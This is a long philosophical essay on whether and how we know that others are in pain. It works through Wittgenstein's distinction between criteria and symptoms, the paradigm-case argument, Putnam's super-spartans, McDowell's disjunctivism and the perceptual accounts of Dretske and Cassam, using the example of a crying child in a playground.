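In the *Blue Book*, Wittgenstein distinguishes two ways of answering the question "How do you know?" His example is angina, which in older medical usage could mean a throat infection. Suppose doctors define angina as an inflammation caused by a particular bacillus. A doctor who says "I found the bacillus in his blood" has given the *criterion* of angina. If she says "His throat is inflamed", she has given a *symptom*, which experience has shown to accompany the bacillus. Saying that people with the bacillus have angina more or less states the definition, while saying that people with inflamed throats have it is a hypothesis.

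He treats toothache in a similar way. When we learned to say that someone has toothache, people pointed out behaviour such as holding one's cheek. Suppose I later notice that people who behave like this always have a red patch on the cheek. If I say that a man has toothache because I can see the patch, and someone asks how I know, I can mention this correlation. If the questioner then asks how I know that a man who holds his cheek has toothache, I might answer that I hold my own cheek when I have toothache. If he asks why I suppose that other people are the same, I have no answer, and Wittgenstein thinks that here "we have come down to conventions". It wouldn't help to add that people who hold their cheeks usually tell us they have toothache, because that only connects holding one's cheek with saying certain words.

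For the child in the playground, crying and holding her knee would be criteria of pain, and a racing pulse would be a symptom. The man on the bench could know what "pain" means without ever having heard that pain speeds up the heart. It is much harder to imagine him knowing what the word means without knowing that people apply it to children who fall over, cry and hold their knees.

Finding the bacillus settles whether a patient has angina, but crying doesn't settle whether a child is in pain, because the child may be crying for attention. Wittgenstein also admits that we could usually say which phenomenon is the criterion and which is a symptom only by making an arbitrary decision. Doctors use the names of diseases without ever deciding, and he thinks this need not be a deplorable lack of clarity.

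### The argument against the sceptic

Some of Wittgenstein's followers used the idea of a criterion to argue that radical doubt about other people's pain misuses the word "pain":

1. Adults teach the word "pain" by applying it to people who hurt themselves, cry and hold the place that hurts.
2. So anyone who has learned the word has learned that such behaviour counts in favour of saying that a person is in pain.
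3. So the behaviour supports the claim because of what "pain" means, and not because somebody discovered a correlation.
4. The sceptic grants the behaviour but doubts the pain in every case.
5. So the sceptic has lost hold of the word he needs to state his doubt.

One might object to the third step that people have simply found by experience that crying goes with pain. *Operationalism and ordinary language* (1965), by the American philosophers Charles Chihara and Jerry Fodor, explains why Wittgensteinians reject this objection, and then criticises them. We can tell that someone is drunk by measuring the alcohol in his blood. But researchers could establish this only by comparing blood tests with cases of drunkenness, so they needed another way to tell who was drunk. That other way might also have depended on a correlation, but the series has to end somewhere. According to the Wittgensteinians,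 it ends with something that shows a person to be drunk because of what "drunk" means. If the same is true of pain, behaviour is the only plausible candidate for this role, and §580 of the *Investigations* does say that an inner process needs outward criteria.

If the sceptic replies that nothing indicates when other people are in pain, it is hard to see how anyone could have taught him the word "pain", or how his teacher could have told whether he had learned it. Chihara and Fodor stress that Wittgenstein accuses the sceptic of departing from the rules that give his own words their meaning, not of contradicting himself.

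The comparison with drunkenness leaves out Mill's view that each of us can observe both sides of the correlation in one case, our own. The argument therefore works only if nobody could learn what pain is from his own case and then apply the idea to others. Malcolm tried to prove this but did not entirely succeed.

### Between proof and evidence

It is also unclear how strong the support in the third step is meant to be. The child's crying and clutching don't entail that she is in pain, since she could be pretending. The sceptic will then ask what justifies the inference from her behaviour to pain. Caraway writes in the dissertation *Criteria* that a criterion does not entail what it is a criterion of, but is not simple inductive evidence, as a symptom is, either.

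Malcolm tried to find a position between the two in his 1954 review of the *Investigations*. He held that once a person satisfies the criterion of being in pain, it makes no sense to suppose that he is not in pain. Yet he denied that any description of the behaviour entails this. A man who groans and writhes may be rehearsing for a play, or a hypnotist may have told him to act as if he were in pain. Behaviour is therefore a criterion only in certain circumstances. Malcolm thought that we could not get an entailment by listing everything that could cancel the criterion, because such a list would have no definite end.

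This position faces a dilemma. If the child satisfies the criterion only when nothing cancels it, then satisfying it settles whether she is in pain, but the man cannot establish that she satisfies it just by watching her cry. If she satisfies it merely by doing what he can see her do, he can establish that she satisfies it, but she may still be pretending. Malcolm himself, whom Passmore quotes in *A Hundred Years of Philosophy*, called this a most difficult region of Wittgenstein's philosophy.

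In 1959 the American philosopher Rogers Albritton examined Wittgenstein's use of the word "criterion". He noticed, as Chihara and Fodor report, that Wittgenstein often writes as if the criterion of a thing were the thing itself, or what we call by its name. This fits angina, whose criterion is the presence of a particular bacillus, but it can't be right for pain, since Wittgenstein denies that "pain" means crying. Albritton suggested that although a man's behaviour cannot entail that he has toothache, it can entail that anyone who knows how he is behaving is *justified in saying* so, unless there is a special reason for caution.

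Chihara and Fodor reach a similar account through the example of basketball. A spectator who has left his seat may learn from the roar of the crowd that the home team has scored. The roar is a symptom, because he has found that it usually follows a basket. The ball's going through the hoop is a criterion, because under the rules this is how a team scores. It isn't a sufficient condition, since the ball must be in play, and it isn't a necessary one, since the attackers also get their points if a defender illegally knocks away a ball that is already on its way down. The rules also don't cover every conceivable case. Chihara and Fodor imagine a ball that swoops about like a swallow, drops towards the thrower's own basket, turns into a bat and gets tangled in the net.

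On their account, a criterion is something that entitles us, because of what a word means, to tell in normal situations that the word applies. Anyone who accepts that the criterion is present but denies that the word applies must show that the situation is abnormal in some way. So if another parent insists that the crying child is not in pain, the man can ask her why, and it isn't enough for her to reply, "Well, she might not be."

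This seems the best account of criteria for an opponent of scepticism, because it explains how behaviour can support a claim because of what the words mean, and yet be *defeasible* (further information could overturn that support). *Wittgenstein and criteria* (Wolgast, 1964) likewise tried to make the notion clear enough to use against scepticism, even if that meant giving up some features that Wittgenstein claimed for it. But Albritton's entailment covers only what we are justified in saying, so the sceptic can grant that everyone in the playground is justified in saying that the child is in pain, and still ask whether she is.

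### Pretending and feeling nothing

One response is that we can make sense of pretended pain only where there is also genuine pain. In §249 Wittgenstein asks whether we are too hasty in assuming that a baby's smile is not a pretence, and remarks that lying is a language-game that people have to learn. A child can pretend to be hurt only after she has learned what hurt people do and what they get by doing it. Gilbert Ryle argued similarly in 1954 that there can be counterfeit coins only where there are genuine ones to copy, so nobody could discover that all coins had always been counterfeit.

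This deals with a worry about pretence but not with radical doubt, because the sceptic's zombies are not pretending. A pretender knows what pain is, hides the fact that she has none and can give herself away, whereas a zombie child cries when she falls because that is how her body works. Ryle's point about coins doesn't help much either, since the sceptic's own pains are enough to give him the idea of genuine pain.

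### Were there any witches?

The argument against the sceptic would be much stronger if the way people teach a word could guarantee that the word is true of something. In the 1940s and 1950s several philosophers thought it could. They belonged to a movement which, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ordinary Language Philosophy*, held that philosophers create their own problems by using words in non-ordinary ways without admitting it. Antony Flew, for example, said that we explain what it is to act "of one's own free will" by describing cases such as a young man who marries the woman he loves when nobody is forcing him to. If the phrase means that sort of thing, a philosopher who says that nobody ever acts freely must mean something else by it. Philosophers call this the *paradigm-case argument*, because it relies on the standard examples used to teach a word. Applied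 to pain, the argument would be that a child crying over a grazed knee is just what we *call* someone in pain, so there must be people in pain.

An English villager in 1580 could have learned the word "witch" in the same way. His parents would have pointed out old women whose neighbours' cows had died after a quarrel, and he would have learned to apply the word as everyone else did. But none of these women was a witch. When Reginald Scot argued in 1584 that such women had no magical powers, he understood the word but thought that it did not apply to any of the standard examples.

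Malcolm had seen part of this difficulty in a 1942 essay on G. E. Moore. He distinguished words that we can explain by description, such as "ghost", from words that a teacher has to explain by showing instances, such as "earlier" and "later". He thought that only words of the second kind must be true of something. "Witch" is like "ghost", because we can describe a witch as someone who has gained magical powers from the devil. If "pain" is like "earlier", no one could make the villager's mistake about pain.

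But a teacher can teach the word "pain" using instances that only seem genuine. The lifelike robots taught a girl to say "It hurts" when she was in pain, though they never felt pain themselves. Malcolm's distinction therefore shows at most that "pain" is true of someone, which the sceptic never denied.

The paradigm-case argument works better for some words than for others. The physicist Arthur Eddington said in the 1920s that his table was mostly empty space, and some people concluded that tables are not really solid. Susan Stebbing, a British philosopher, replied that we learn what "solid" means from things like tables. Her reply is convincing because being solid, in the everyday sense, does not depend on anything hidden. If we can lean on the table without going through it, it is solid, whatever physicists find inside. "Witch" is different because people who call a woman a witch are making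 a claim about the source of her supposed powers, and that claim may be false of everyone they call a witch.

Children seem to learn "pain", like "solid", from examples and not from a definition. But "pain" is like "witch" in the way that matters here, because we apply it to people based on what they do but take it to be true only if they also *feel* something. So the standard examples could in principle all turn out not to be cases of pain, at least if we consider only how the word is taught.

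### Tracks in a cloud chamber

Chihara and Fodor accept that children learn words like "pain" from other people, but deny that this requires criteria. The argument about drunkenness depends on the assumption that if we can infer one thing from another, either the meaning of a word connects them or someone has observed that they go together. Their counterexample is the cloud chamber, a device in which fast charged particles leave thin trails of vapour. The physicist C. T. R. Wilson did not find out what "the path of a charged particle" means by learning how the chamber works, so the trails are not a criterion. He also couldn't have compared the trails with particles he had already observed in some other way. Scientists accept that the trails show the paths of particles because this hypothesis explains the trails, leads to successful predictions and has no comparable rival.

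Chihara and Fodor suggest that crying may be like the trail and pain like the particle. On this view, children pick up a theory, or network of connected ideas, about how people work, and pain is the best explanation of crying. One might object that nobody teaches children such a complicated theory. Chihara and Fodor answer that nobody teaches them grammar in any detail either, yet they master it after hearing relatively few sentences.

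Chihara and Fodor support their proposal with research on dreams. In *Dreaming* (1959), Malcolm argued that the criterion of someone's having dreamt is what he reports when he wakes up. On this view, it is unclear what it means to say that a man has completely forgotten a dream that he showed no sign of having. The view also implies that scientists who use brain recordings to measure how long dreams last have given the word "dream" a new criterion and so a new meaning. Both conclusions are hard to believe. Chihara and Fodor also point out that scientists expected brain recordings to match people's reports *before* anyone had observed that they did. This expectation would have been irrational if a recording could only be a symptom, since there was no observed correlation to support it. It was reasonable if the scientists took both the recording and the report to be signs of the same event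 in the sleeper.

This refutes the claim that all evidence must be either a criterion or a symptom. A Wittgensteinian can accept this and give up Malcolm's account of dreams. Wittgenstein thought that criteria and symptoms change places as science develops, and in §354 he warns that this fluctuation "makes it look as if there were nothing at all but symptoms". No single piece of behaviour has a fixed connection with pain, but it doesn't follow that behaviour as a whole is connected with pain only in ways we have discovered by experience.

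Chihara and Fodor deny that pain has a criterion, but they agree that it is no mere accident that people who cry out are often in pain, whereas it is an accident that someone hasn't read most of the books in his library. If a child's idea of pain comes from a network in which injuries cause pains and pains make people cry, then someone who rejected all these connections would no longer be talking about pain. So the disagreement is partly about whether the meaning of "pain" connects it to crying directly or only through the rest of the network.

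The sceptic's position is very different on the two views, however. The physicist Ernst Mach refused for most of his life to believe in atoms, perhaps out of stubbornness, but he understood the word "atom". If pains are like atoms, a sceptic who refuses to believe in other people's pains may be just as stubborn, but he understands the word "pain". Fodor attacked the supposed link between meaning and knowledge. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jerry A. Fodor*, he held that we don't need a logical connection between mind and behaviour to know what others feel or to learn the words for it. He also thought that Wittgenstein's followers had confused belief in inner causes of behaviour with belief in a non-physical mind, even though a pain can be the inner cause of a cry and still be a state of the brain.

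The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a Wittgensteinian worry about this approach, besides the familiar one that it leaves out how pain feels. If pain causes the crying, the crying could have had another cause, which brings back the possibility that mine is the only mind. This makes the theory less attractive but doesn't show that it is false. If such radical doubt does make sense, an account of pain is right to allow for it.

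### Putnam's super-spartans

Hilary Putnam, another American philosopher, attacked the connection between pain and behaviour directly. *Brains and Behavior* (Putnam, 1965), first given as a talk in 1961, compares pain with polio. After scientists discovered that a virus causes polio, doctors said that some patients with all the symptoms, but without the virus, had not had polio. They did not think they were changing the meaning of the word. "Polio" had always meant, roughly, the disease normally responsible for certain symptoms. In the same way, we can explain "pain" as the feeling that people normally express by wincing or saying "ouch". But pain is the cause of this behaviour, and a cause can occur without its usual effects.

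Putnam imagines a community of "super-spartans", whose adults have trained themselves to suppress all wincing, screaming and sweating. They feel pain and dislike it as much as we do, and will sometimes say so, but in a pleasant, even voice. Their children still cry at first, so someone might say that the children's behaviour entitles us to speak of pain in this community. Putnam therefore supposes that after millions of years the children are born speaking the language and believing, like their parents, that it is important not to show pain, so that nobody in the community has any natural pain-behaviour.

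Putnam then goes further and describes "super-super-spartans", who won't even admit that they feel pain. They pretend not to know the word. But one of them may think to himself, "If it goes on one minute longer I shall scream", and then remember that this would disgrace his family. If the story contains no hidden contradiction, the statement that a creature is in pain doesn't entail anything about how it behaves, or even how it would normally behave. Putnam thinks anyone who denies this has confused "preconditions for talking about pain" with preconditions for its existence.

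A behaviourist may object that nobody could find out whether the super-super-spartans feel anything. Putnam replies that we might detect waves coming from their brains and find a simple way of decoding them into English. If the same method also revealed what human beings were thinking, we would have good reason to trust it for the super-super-spartans. He compares this with how scientists know that there is cadmium in the sun. They have never heated cadmium there, but they recognise its lines in the spectrum of sunlight, and this fits everything else they know.

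Putnam's story does not quite separate pain from behaviour. The super-spartans suppress their cries by a great effort of will, so their pain still makes them want to cry out. Putnam allows that there may be logical reasons why creatures in pain must want to avoid it, and insists only that a desire is not behaviour. His decoded brain waves are convincing mainly because they amount to sentences like "This pain is intolerable". He even says that the super-super-spartans "tell" us about their pains unwillingly. So the evidence that persuades us is very close to an avowal, which Wittgenstein counts as an expression of pain.

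A Wittgensteinian can also accept Putnam's whole story about the super-spartans, since Wittgenstein requires only that whatever feels pain be a human being or behave like one. The super-spartans, unlike a stone, meet this requirement because they talk, argue, bring up children and worry about their families' honour.

The main limitation of Putnam's super-spartan example, when applied to the man on the bench, is that it describes pain without pain-behaviour, whereas the sceptic is worried about pain-behaviour without pain. Even if a whole species could suffer in silence, a child's crying might still be excellent grounds for saying that she is in pain, just as the usual symptoms of polio can be a good reason to call a doctor even though some people have the disease without them. To threaten the argument from criteria, we would have to reverse the example and imagine a community of people who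 scream, limp and ask for painkillers but feel nothing. Putnam's comparison with polio is a more serious challenge than the super-spartans because it supports this possibility too, since symptoms can have an unusual cause.

### Rules and facts

The rules of basketball make it true that a team has scored, so if the ball goes through the hoop and the team has satisfied all the other rules, nobody could discover that it had not really scored. The rules for using the word "pain" don't make it true that someone is in pain, because babies were in pain long before anyone had a word for it. Similarly, if we all agreed to treat a wet pavement as a criterion of rain, we would only change what we were willing to call "rain", and would not make it rain whenever someone washed the street.

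A Wittgensteinian can answer that the comparison works because we already have a meaning for "rain", which we can hold fixed while we imagine changing the rule. The sceptic likewise needs an understanding of pain that goes beyond the rules for using the word "pain" when he says that the child may satisfy them all and still not be in pain. He will say that he gets this understanding from how his own pains feel. So the argument from criteria succeeds against him only if he has no such understanding, or if he could not apply it to anyone else. We cannot settle whether either is true from the facts about how people teach and use the word.

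A person who saw the child fall, cry and hold her knee, and who regarded this as no reason at all to say that she was in pain, would not understand the word "pain". The sceptic is rarely such a person. He knows when to say "She's hurt", says it when his own daughter falls over, and can list the circumstances in which he would take it back. He therefore understands the word, and the fifth step of the argument against him fails. He doubts whether the statements in which he uses the word correctly are all true.

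The mere possibility that a child could cry and feel nothing is not, however, a reason to think that *this* child feels nothing, and without such a reason the man on the bench is entitled to say that she is in pain. Philosophers disagree about whether this entitlement amounts to knowledge. Wright's *Second Thoughts About Criteria* (1984) defends a defeasible notion of criteria, while John McDowell thinks that nobody can know something on grounds that leave open whether it is false. But both the sceptic and many of his critics have so far assumed that the man sees only the crying and must judge from it whether she is in pain.

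## Can we see that someone else is in pain?

Parents in a playground say that they can see that a child is hurt, and rarely that they have inferred it. John McDowell took this way of speaking literally. In a 1978 passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, he wrote that one can "literally perceive" in another person's face or behaviour that he is in pain. On this view, the child's pain shows in her crying and is not hidden behind it. Many philosophers have instead treated the parents' words as a loose way of speaking, because they think that a parent strictly sees only a noisy, moving body.

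Nobody claims that we can see every feeling, since a guest with a headache can smile through dinner. But if we can sometimes see what someone feels, the man can know that the child is in pain without inferring it from her crying, whether by Mill's analogy or by Pargetter's inference to the best explanation.

### Duddington and Scheler

In a 1919 paper, Natalie Duddington maintained that we know other minds as directly as we know physical things. She meant that nothing stands between the knower and what he knows, though he may not know everything about it. Lucy O'Brien's lecture *Duddington and Our Awareness of Others Minds* quotes her comparison with a table. We see the table without seeing its atoms, and we can likewise see that someone has a mind without seeing most of what is in it.

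Duddington thought Mill's argument from analogy ridiculous as an account of how we come to believe in other minds. A child of two understands "mother is angry", but on Mill's account she must already have noticed how her own voice sounds when she is angry and compared it with her mother's. This is a good objection if Mill was describing how children acquire the belief, but it is weaker if he was explaining what justifies it, since an adult can find an argument for something she has believed since she was two.

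Duddington also argued against the idea that we could be directly aware of someone else's pain only by feeling it. When a machine connected the man to the child's mental states, he felt a pain in the knee, but that pain was his own. Duddington distinguished "enjoying" a pain, her technical term for having it, from "contemplating" it. Someone who sympathizes with a miserable friend contemplates the friend's pain. He may suffer too, but he can tell his own suffering from his friend's. If she is right, the machine failed because it gave the man a pain of his own instead of making him aware of the child's.

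The German philosopher Max Scheler had made similar claims in 1913. He wrote that we believe we are directly acquainted with a person's joy in his laughter and with his sorrow in his tears. He considered the objection that no stimulus reaches us from another person's mind. Light travels to the man's eye from the child's face, not from her pain. Scheler thought this objection ignores the "expressive unity" of behaviour. One could also reply that light reaches us only from the skin of a peach, yet we can often see that the peach is ripe. But we learned what ripe peaches look like by biting into them, and nobody can check the child's pain in a comparable way.

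Scheler also described three ways of responding to a crying child. Someone may see her face without seeing distress in it, see the distress but not care, or see it and feel for her. This helps explain how a bully can enjoy the child's pain, since he sees the same distress as a kind person and differs only in how he feels about it.

Neither philosopher makes clear how this allows for pretence. A child can look miserable when nothing is wrong, which might suggest that the man only ever sees how the child looks.

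### Wright's second thoughts

Crispin Wright approached the difficulty through the idea of a criterion, something that counts in favour of a claim because of what the words mean. He tried to sharpen this idea in a 1978 lecture, but by 1984 he doubted that it was much use against the sceptic. Philosophers wanted criteria to provide knowledge that no sceptic could challenge, but they also accepted that criteria are defeasible, meaning that further evidence can overturn them. Wright asked how both could be true, since if the man has conclusive grounds for saying that the child is in pain, nothing he learns later should be able to undermine them.

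The usual answer was that her crying entitles the man to *claim* that he knows, though he may have to withdraw the claim if he sees her wink at a friend. Wright asked what his knowledge consists in when the claim is true. If he can be aware of the fact that makes it true, it is unclear why he should settle for criteria. If he can't, everything will seem the same to him whether he knows or not. Appealing to a convention of treating crying as a reason doesn't help, because people might also have a convention of treating snowdrops in January as a reason to expect a dry March, and that would be no better than a superstition.

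We could give up the word "know" and say only that the man's belief is reasonable. Wright thought that little depended on the word, and called knowledge "something of a red herring" in these discussions. But he argued that the sceptic can still raise a doubt. Nobody can properly say "She's hurt" while expecting to take it back in five minutes, whereas a chess player may advance a bishop while fully expecting to move it back. By saying that she is hurt, the man therefore commits himself to a view about what he will find out later, and the sceptic can ask what makes that view reasonable.

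Wright's example is a patient called Jones, who sits miserably in a dentist's waiting room and says he has a badly infected tooth. It seems reasonable to believe that he has toothache. But if a great many people had been faking toothache to get out of compulsory games, we might hesitate to believe Jones, even with no particular reason to suspect him. So whether his behaviour is a good reason to believe him depends partly on how often people fake toothache, which we can't learn from the meaning of "toothache". One might reply that if pretence became too common, the word would lose its meaning. Wright answered that we don't have to suppose that most people who seem to have toothache are faking, only that we can no longer tell who is faking often enough to rely on how people behave.

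Wright thought that if meaning depends entirely on when we may assert things, the sceptic's question becomes one about the step from what the man has seen so far to what he will see later, instead of the step from outward behaviour to an inner feeling. This would be progress, since doubt about the child would then be no worse than doubt about tomorrow's weather. But a zombie child would never wink at a friend or otherwise give herself away, so a sceptic who worries about zombies is not worried about what the man will find out later. Wright's version leaves this worry out only if there is nothing more to the child's being in pain than what could entitle people to say so, and the sceptic would deny that.

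### Two children who look alike

McDowell was not willing to settle for reasonable belief. In a 1982 lecture he held that if the man's grounds leave open the possibility that the child is not in pain, then he doesn't know that she is. This sounds like a gift to the sceptic, who can argue as follows:

1. When a child is pretending, the man sees only behaviour that could occur without pain.
2. He cannot tell a good pretence from the real thing.
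3. So when a child is really hurt, he also sees only behaviour that could occur without pain.
4. So he never knows, just by looking, that a child is in pain.

McDowell rejected the third step. Suppose two girls, Ada and Bea, fall off the same climbing frame on different afternoons. Ada has hurt her knee. Bea is unhurt, but she is a gifted actress and saw how much attention Ada got. Each girl cries and holds her knee, and the man on the bench cannot see any difference.

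| | Ada, who is hurt | Bea, who is acting |
|---|---|---|
| What the man sees | a child showing her pain | a child who only seems to be showing pain |
| Does she meet the criterion of pain? | yes | no, she only seems to |
| Could he have this view of her if she were not in pain? | no | yes |
| Does he know that she is in pain? | yes | no, because she isn't |
| Does she look any different from the other girl? | no | no |

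Philosophers call this account *disjunctive* because it describes the man as seeing either a child showing her pain or a child who merely appears to. According to McDowell, there is nothing that the man sees in both cases and has to interpret. The notes to the Stanford entry say that McDowell rejected the idea of a "highest common factor", which leads people to think of behaviour as neutral information about the mind.

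Malcolm's account of criteria faced a dilemma over whether someone pretending to be in pain can meet the criterion of pain. McDowell held that a pretender can't meet it, but that the man can still establish, just by watching, that a child does. Ada meets the criterion in front of him, so he can see that she does. He does not experience her pain itself, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, but he sees something that could not be there without it.

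The third step of the sceptic's argument looks like a mistake. A genuine banknote is still money even if the shopkeeper who accepts it can't tell it from a good forgery. But a shopkeeper can have money without knowing it, whereas the man is supposed to have a reason for what he believes. The sceptic will say that a reason is no use to someone who can't tell whether he has it.

### Which case is this?

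The sceptic can therefore accept everything in the table and still ask the man which column he is in. In Ada's case there is no longer a gap between the crying and the pain, but the man faces a very similar question. Instead of wondering whether there is pain behind the crying, he can now wonder whether this is the kind of crying that shows pain.

McDowell replied that people who press this question are mistaken about where our fallibility lies. It lies in the man's ability to recognise children who are hurt, which sometimes fails, as it does with Bea. That ability can still give him knowledge when it works.

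*Criteria for indefeasible knowledge* argues that the premises of McDowell's argument seem to be inconsistent. The philosopher Duncan Pritchard has defended a view, largely inspired by McDowell, on which someone who sees that something is so has a reason that guarantees its truth, and can know by reflection that he has this reason. But if the man could know by reflection that he had such a reason in Ada's case, he could apparently tell her case from Bea's, and McDowell grants at the start of his argument that the man can't.

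One possible answer is that being unable to tell two things apart may work in only one direction. A very drunk man may be convinced that he is sober, but a sober man can still know that he is sober. Similarly, the man on the bench may be unable to know, while he watches Bea, that she is acting, but that alone doesn't prevent him from knowing, while he watches Ada, that she isn't acting. This removes the inconsistency, but it doesn't help him convince anyone who doubts that Ada is hurt. He can only say that he sees that she is, and this is no more convincing than a sober man's assurance that he is sober, since drunks say the same.

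So McDowell has removed an argument that nobody could know such things by looking, without giving the man independent assurance that he does know them. That may be enough for someone who wanted to understand how knowledge of other minds is possible. Gomes notes that McDowell starts from the possibility of pretence but at once turns it into a lesson about knowledge of any kind. The same lesson applies to tables, which we can see even though we might be hallucinating. But a sceptic about other minds may think that pain, unlike a table, could never be visible. McDowell's account assumes, without proving it, that behaviour can make pain visible, and explains how this is compatible with pretence.

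### Seeing the anger and seeing that he is angry

The American philosopher Fred Dretske thought the trouble came from confusing two kinds of seeing. In *Perception and other minds* (1973), he distinguished seeing a person's pain, which he thought we cannot do, from seeing *that* the person is in pain, which we often can. Similarly, we can see from its glow that a metal rod is hot without seeing the heat, and we can see that a man is wealthy without seeing his wealth.

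Gomes, in *Other Minds and Perceived Identity*, sets out Dretske's conditions for seeing that something is so by seeing the thing itself. Applied to a man called Tom and his wife Sally, they say that Sally sees that Tom is angry only if:

1. Tom is angry.
2. Sally sees Tom.
3. In these conditions, Tom would not look the way he now looks to her unless he were angry.
4. Sally believes that the third condition holds, and so takes him to be angry.

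The third condition matters most. Tom's wife may meet it when a stranger would not, because she knows how he looks when he is merely tired. The condition also makes knowledge depend on facts the onlooker may never think about. If Ada often faked injuries and would have looked the same today without an injury, the man would not see that she was in pain, even though she was.

A zombie would look exactly like Ada, so nobody can see that she isn't one. Dretske accepted this and, according to the Stanford entry, held that we can know *what* other people feel but only presume that they feel anything at all. If Ada is in pain, it follows that she has feelings, but Dretske denied that we always know what follows from the things we know. In his best-known example, a visitor to a zoo knows that the animals in front of her are zebras but doesn't know that they aren't cleverly painted mules. Many philosophers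 find this hard to accept, because "I know she's in pain, but for all I know she has never felt anything" sounds like a contradiction.

Quassim Cassam, a British philosopher, tried to avoid this result in a 2007 book. In his example, a colleague harshly criticises a college bursar's financial plans at a meeting. The bursar's face is flushed, his hands are twitching and his jaw is set, and Cassam can see that he is furious. Cassam agreed with Dretske that seeing that the bursar is furious doesn't require seeing the anger itself, and with McDowell that the bursar's behaviour manifests his anger and is not merely a reliable sign of it. But he thought that anyone who sees that the bursar is furious can also know that the bursar has a mind, and that we don't have to prove that other minds exist before we find out what they are thinking.

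Cassam answered the zombie objection by pointing out that Dretske's fourth condition requires the onlooker to *believe*, but not to know, that the bursar would not look like this unless he were angry. The onlooker would need to know this only in order to know that he knows the bursar is angry, and we don't ask that much of someone who sees that a rod is hot.

This is more natural than Dretske's position, but it makes it suspiciously easy to know that the bursar is not a zombie. The onlooker starts by assuming that the bursar would not look furious without being furious, then concludes that the bursar is furious and so not a zombie. In the same way, a driver who trusted her fuel gauge could "discover" that it was accurate just by reading it and believing what she read. Cassam can answer that he was explaining how knowledge is possible, not trying to persuade a sceptic.

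Gomes raises a different objection, that to see that the bursar is angry, Cassam must understand that the bursar's state is of the same type as his own anger. Cassam suggested that he could sometimes see this too, by getting angry at how the bursar is being treated and seeing that the two of them are equally angry. Gomes replies that we normally see that a bookcase is taller than a door only if we see both. Cassam sees the bursar, but he does not see himself being angry. A mirror would not help, because he would then be judging his own anger by his looks. The puzzle was how anger he knows about *without* looking can be the same as anger he sees in others. So an account of how we see other people's feelings still needs a solution to the conceptual problem.

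According to Eilan, in *On Knowing I am Not Alone in the Universe*, Cassam has since come to think that knowledge of other minds can be both perceptual and inferential. If Cassam is right, the man could see that Ada is in pain and still be inferring it.

### More than watching

Duddington left largely unexplained why seeing a living body should amount to seeing a mind. In a 2025 lecture, O'Brien answers that actions are themselves mental occurrences. On this view, when Mill asked how he knew that the "walking and speaking figures" around him had minds, he had already partly answered his question by calling them that, because we perceive someone's mind at work when we see her walk or hear her speak.

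This account fits looking and talking better than pain, because pain is not an action. Ada puts her hand on her knee, but she doesn't do the pain. If O'Brien is right, the man can see that Ada has a mind more directly than he can see that she is in pain, which is the reverse of Dretske's view. O'Brien admits that her account of action offers little to a sceptic who doesn't already share it.

O'Brien therefore turns from watching people to being watched. If you are reading on a tube train and notice that a stranger keeps looking at you, you become awkwardly aware of your clothes, face and posture. Following Jean-Paul Sartre, O'Brien compares this with Descartes's "I think, therefore I am". Descartes could not doubt his own existence while he was thinking, and she argues that people who feel self-conscious under someone else's gaze cannot at the same time believe that they have always been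 alone in the world.

O'Brien accepts that people can feel watched when nobody is there. She claims only that the capacity for such feelings makes no sense without a commitment to the existence of others. But Stroud's objection to Strawson applies here too, since a commitment we cannot give up might still be mistaken. O'Brien replies that she isn't offering a proof from evidence, and that a person who understood her own feelings could not treat solipsism as a real possibility. That seems true of the passenger on the train, though it describes what she can believe more clearly than how she knows that others exist.

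Eilan thinks that perception alone could never have given us the idea of another person. Looking at a hot coal is enough for someone to think "*This* is hot", but Eilan argues that looking at a body, for however long, would not give her the idea of another "I" with its own point of view. Once she has that idea, she can use it in judging what she sees, so Eilan can agree that "This person is sad" sometimes expresses knowledge. In a lecture for the Royal Institute of Philosophy's 2025–26 series *Philosophy in Retrospect and Prospect*, Eilan looks for the source of the idea in the way people address one another as "you". The man on the bench would then be an odd example to start with, because he has only been watching. The child might do more to show him that she is a person by calling out to him for help.

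## What doubt about other people remains?

In §303 of the *Investigations*, Wittgenstein challenges the reader to try "in a real case" to doubt someone else's fear or pain. A man who doubts whether the ice on a pond will hold him stays on the bank. But if the man in the playground has read some philosophy and tells himself, while the child screams, that she may feel nothing, he will go to her anyway. His doubt does not affect what he does in the way that doubts normally do. Vaaja says the same about watching a flame burn someone who then screams.

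The challenge follows the complaint that I can only *believe* that another person is in pain, whereas I *know* it when I am. Wittgenstein answers that we can put "I believe" in front of "He is in pain", but that this only swaps one form of words for another. In an example from Part II of the book, a doctor asks how a patient is feeling, the nurse replies that he is groaning, and they give him more painkillers. One might say that they are presupposing that the groans are genuine. Wittgenstein asks whether a presupposition doesn't imply a doubt, and points out that doubt may be entirely lacking.

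But people can be unable to doubt something and still lack good grounds for believing it. A juror may be unable to doubt that the defendant is guilty and yet see that the prosecution has not proved it. Likewise, the sceptic can go to the child as quickly as anyone and still hold that nobody has shown that she is in pain. So §303 shows that radical doubt has no place in how we live, which most sceptics admit, but it does not show that such doubt is mistaken.

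Wittgenstein also wrote about the doubts people actually have about one another. These remarks date from the last years of his life and appear in section xi of Part II of the *Philosophical Investigations* and in notes that his editors later published as *Last Writings on the Philosophy of Psychology*.

### Learning to pretend

Nobody suspects a newborn of faking its cries. According to Vaaja, Wittgenstein thinks this is because people have to learn to pretend, not because we have found newborns to be honest. Someone who has not yet learned to pretend can be neither honest nor dishonest. In §250 Wittgenstein says much the same about dogs. We might teach a dog to howl as if it were in pain, but it would not be trying to deceive anyone.

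It makes sense to suspect someone of pretending to be in pain only with some people and at some times. Parents don't suspect a newborn at all. They may slightly suspect a four-year-old who has noticed that crying gets them treats, and they have more suspicion of a fourteen-year-old on the morning of a maths test.

We can still be wrong about people who are unable to pretend. Wittgenstein says that pretending is only a special case of expressing pain without being in pain. A man may groan in his sleep, for example, and wake up with nothing the matter.

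People have even doubted in practice whether newborns feel pain. As late as the 1980s, many surgeons operated on newborns with little or no anaesthetic, partly because they believed that a baby's nervous system was too immature for it to feel pain. They thought the crying was a reflex, not pretence.

### Evidence too fine for rules

A child wails behind the climbing frame. A man stands up, but the child's mother goes on talking to a friend. "That isn't her hurt cry," she says. He asks how she can tell, and she doesn't know.

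Wittgenstein calls this kind of evidence "imponderable" and says it includes "subtleties of glance, of gesture, of tone". He thinks he could perhaps tell a genuine loving look from a pretended one without being able to describe the difference. New words would not necessarily help, although a very talented painter might be able to paint both looks.

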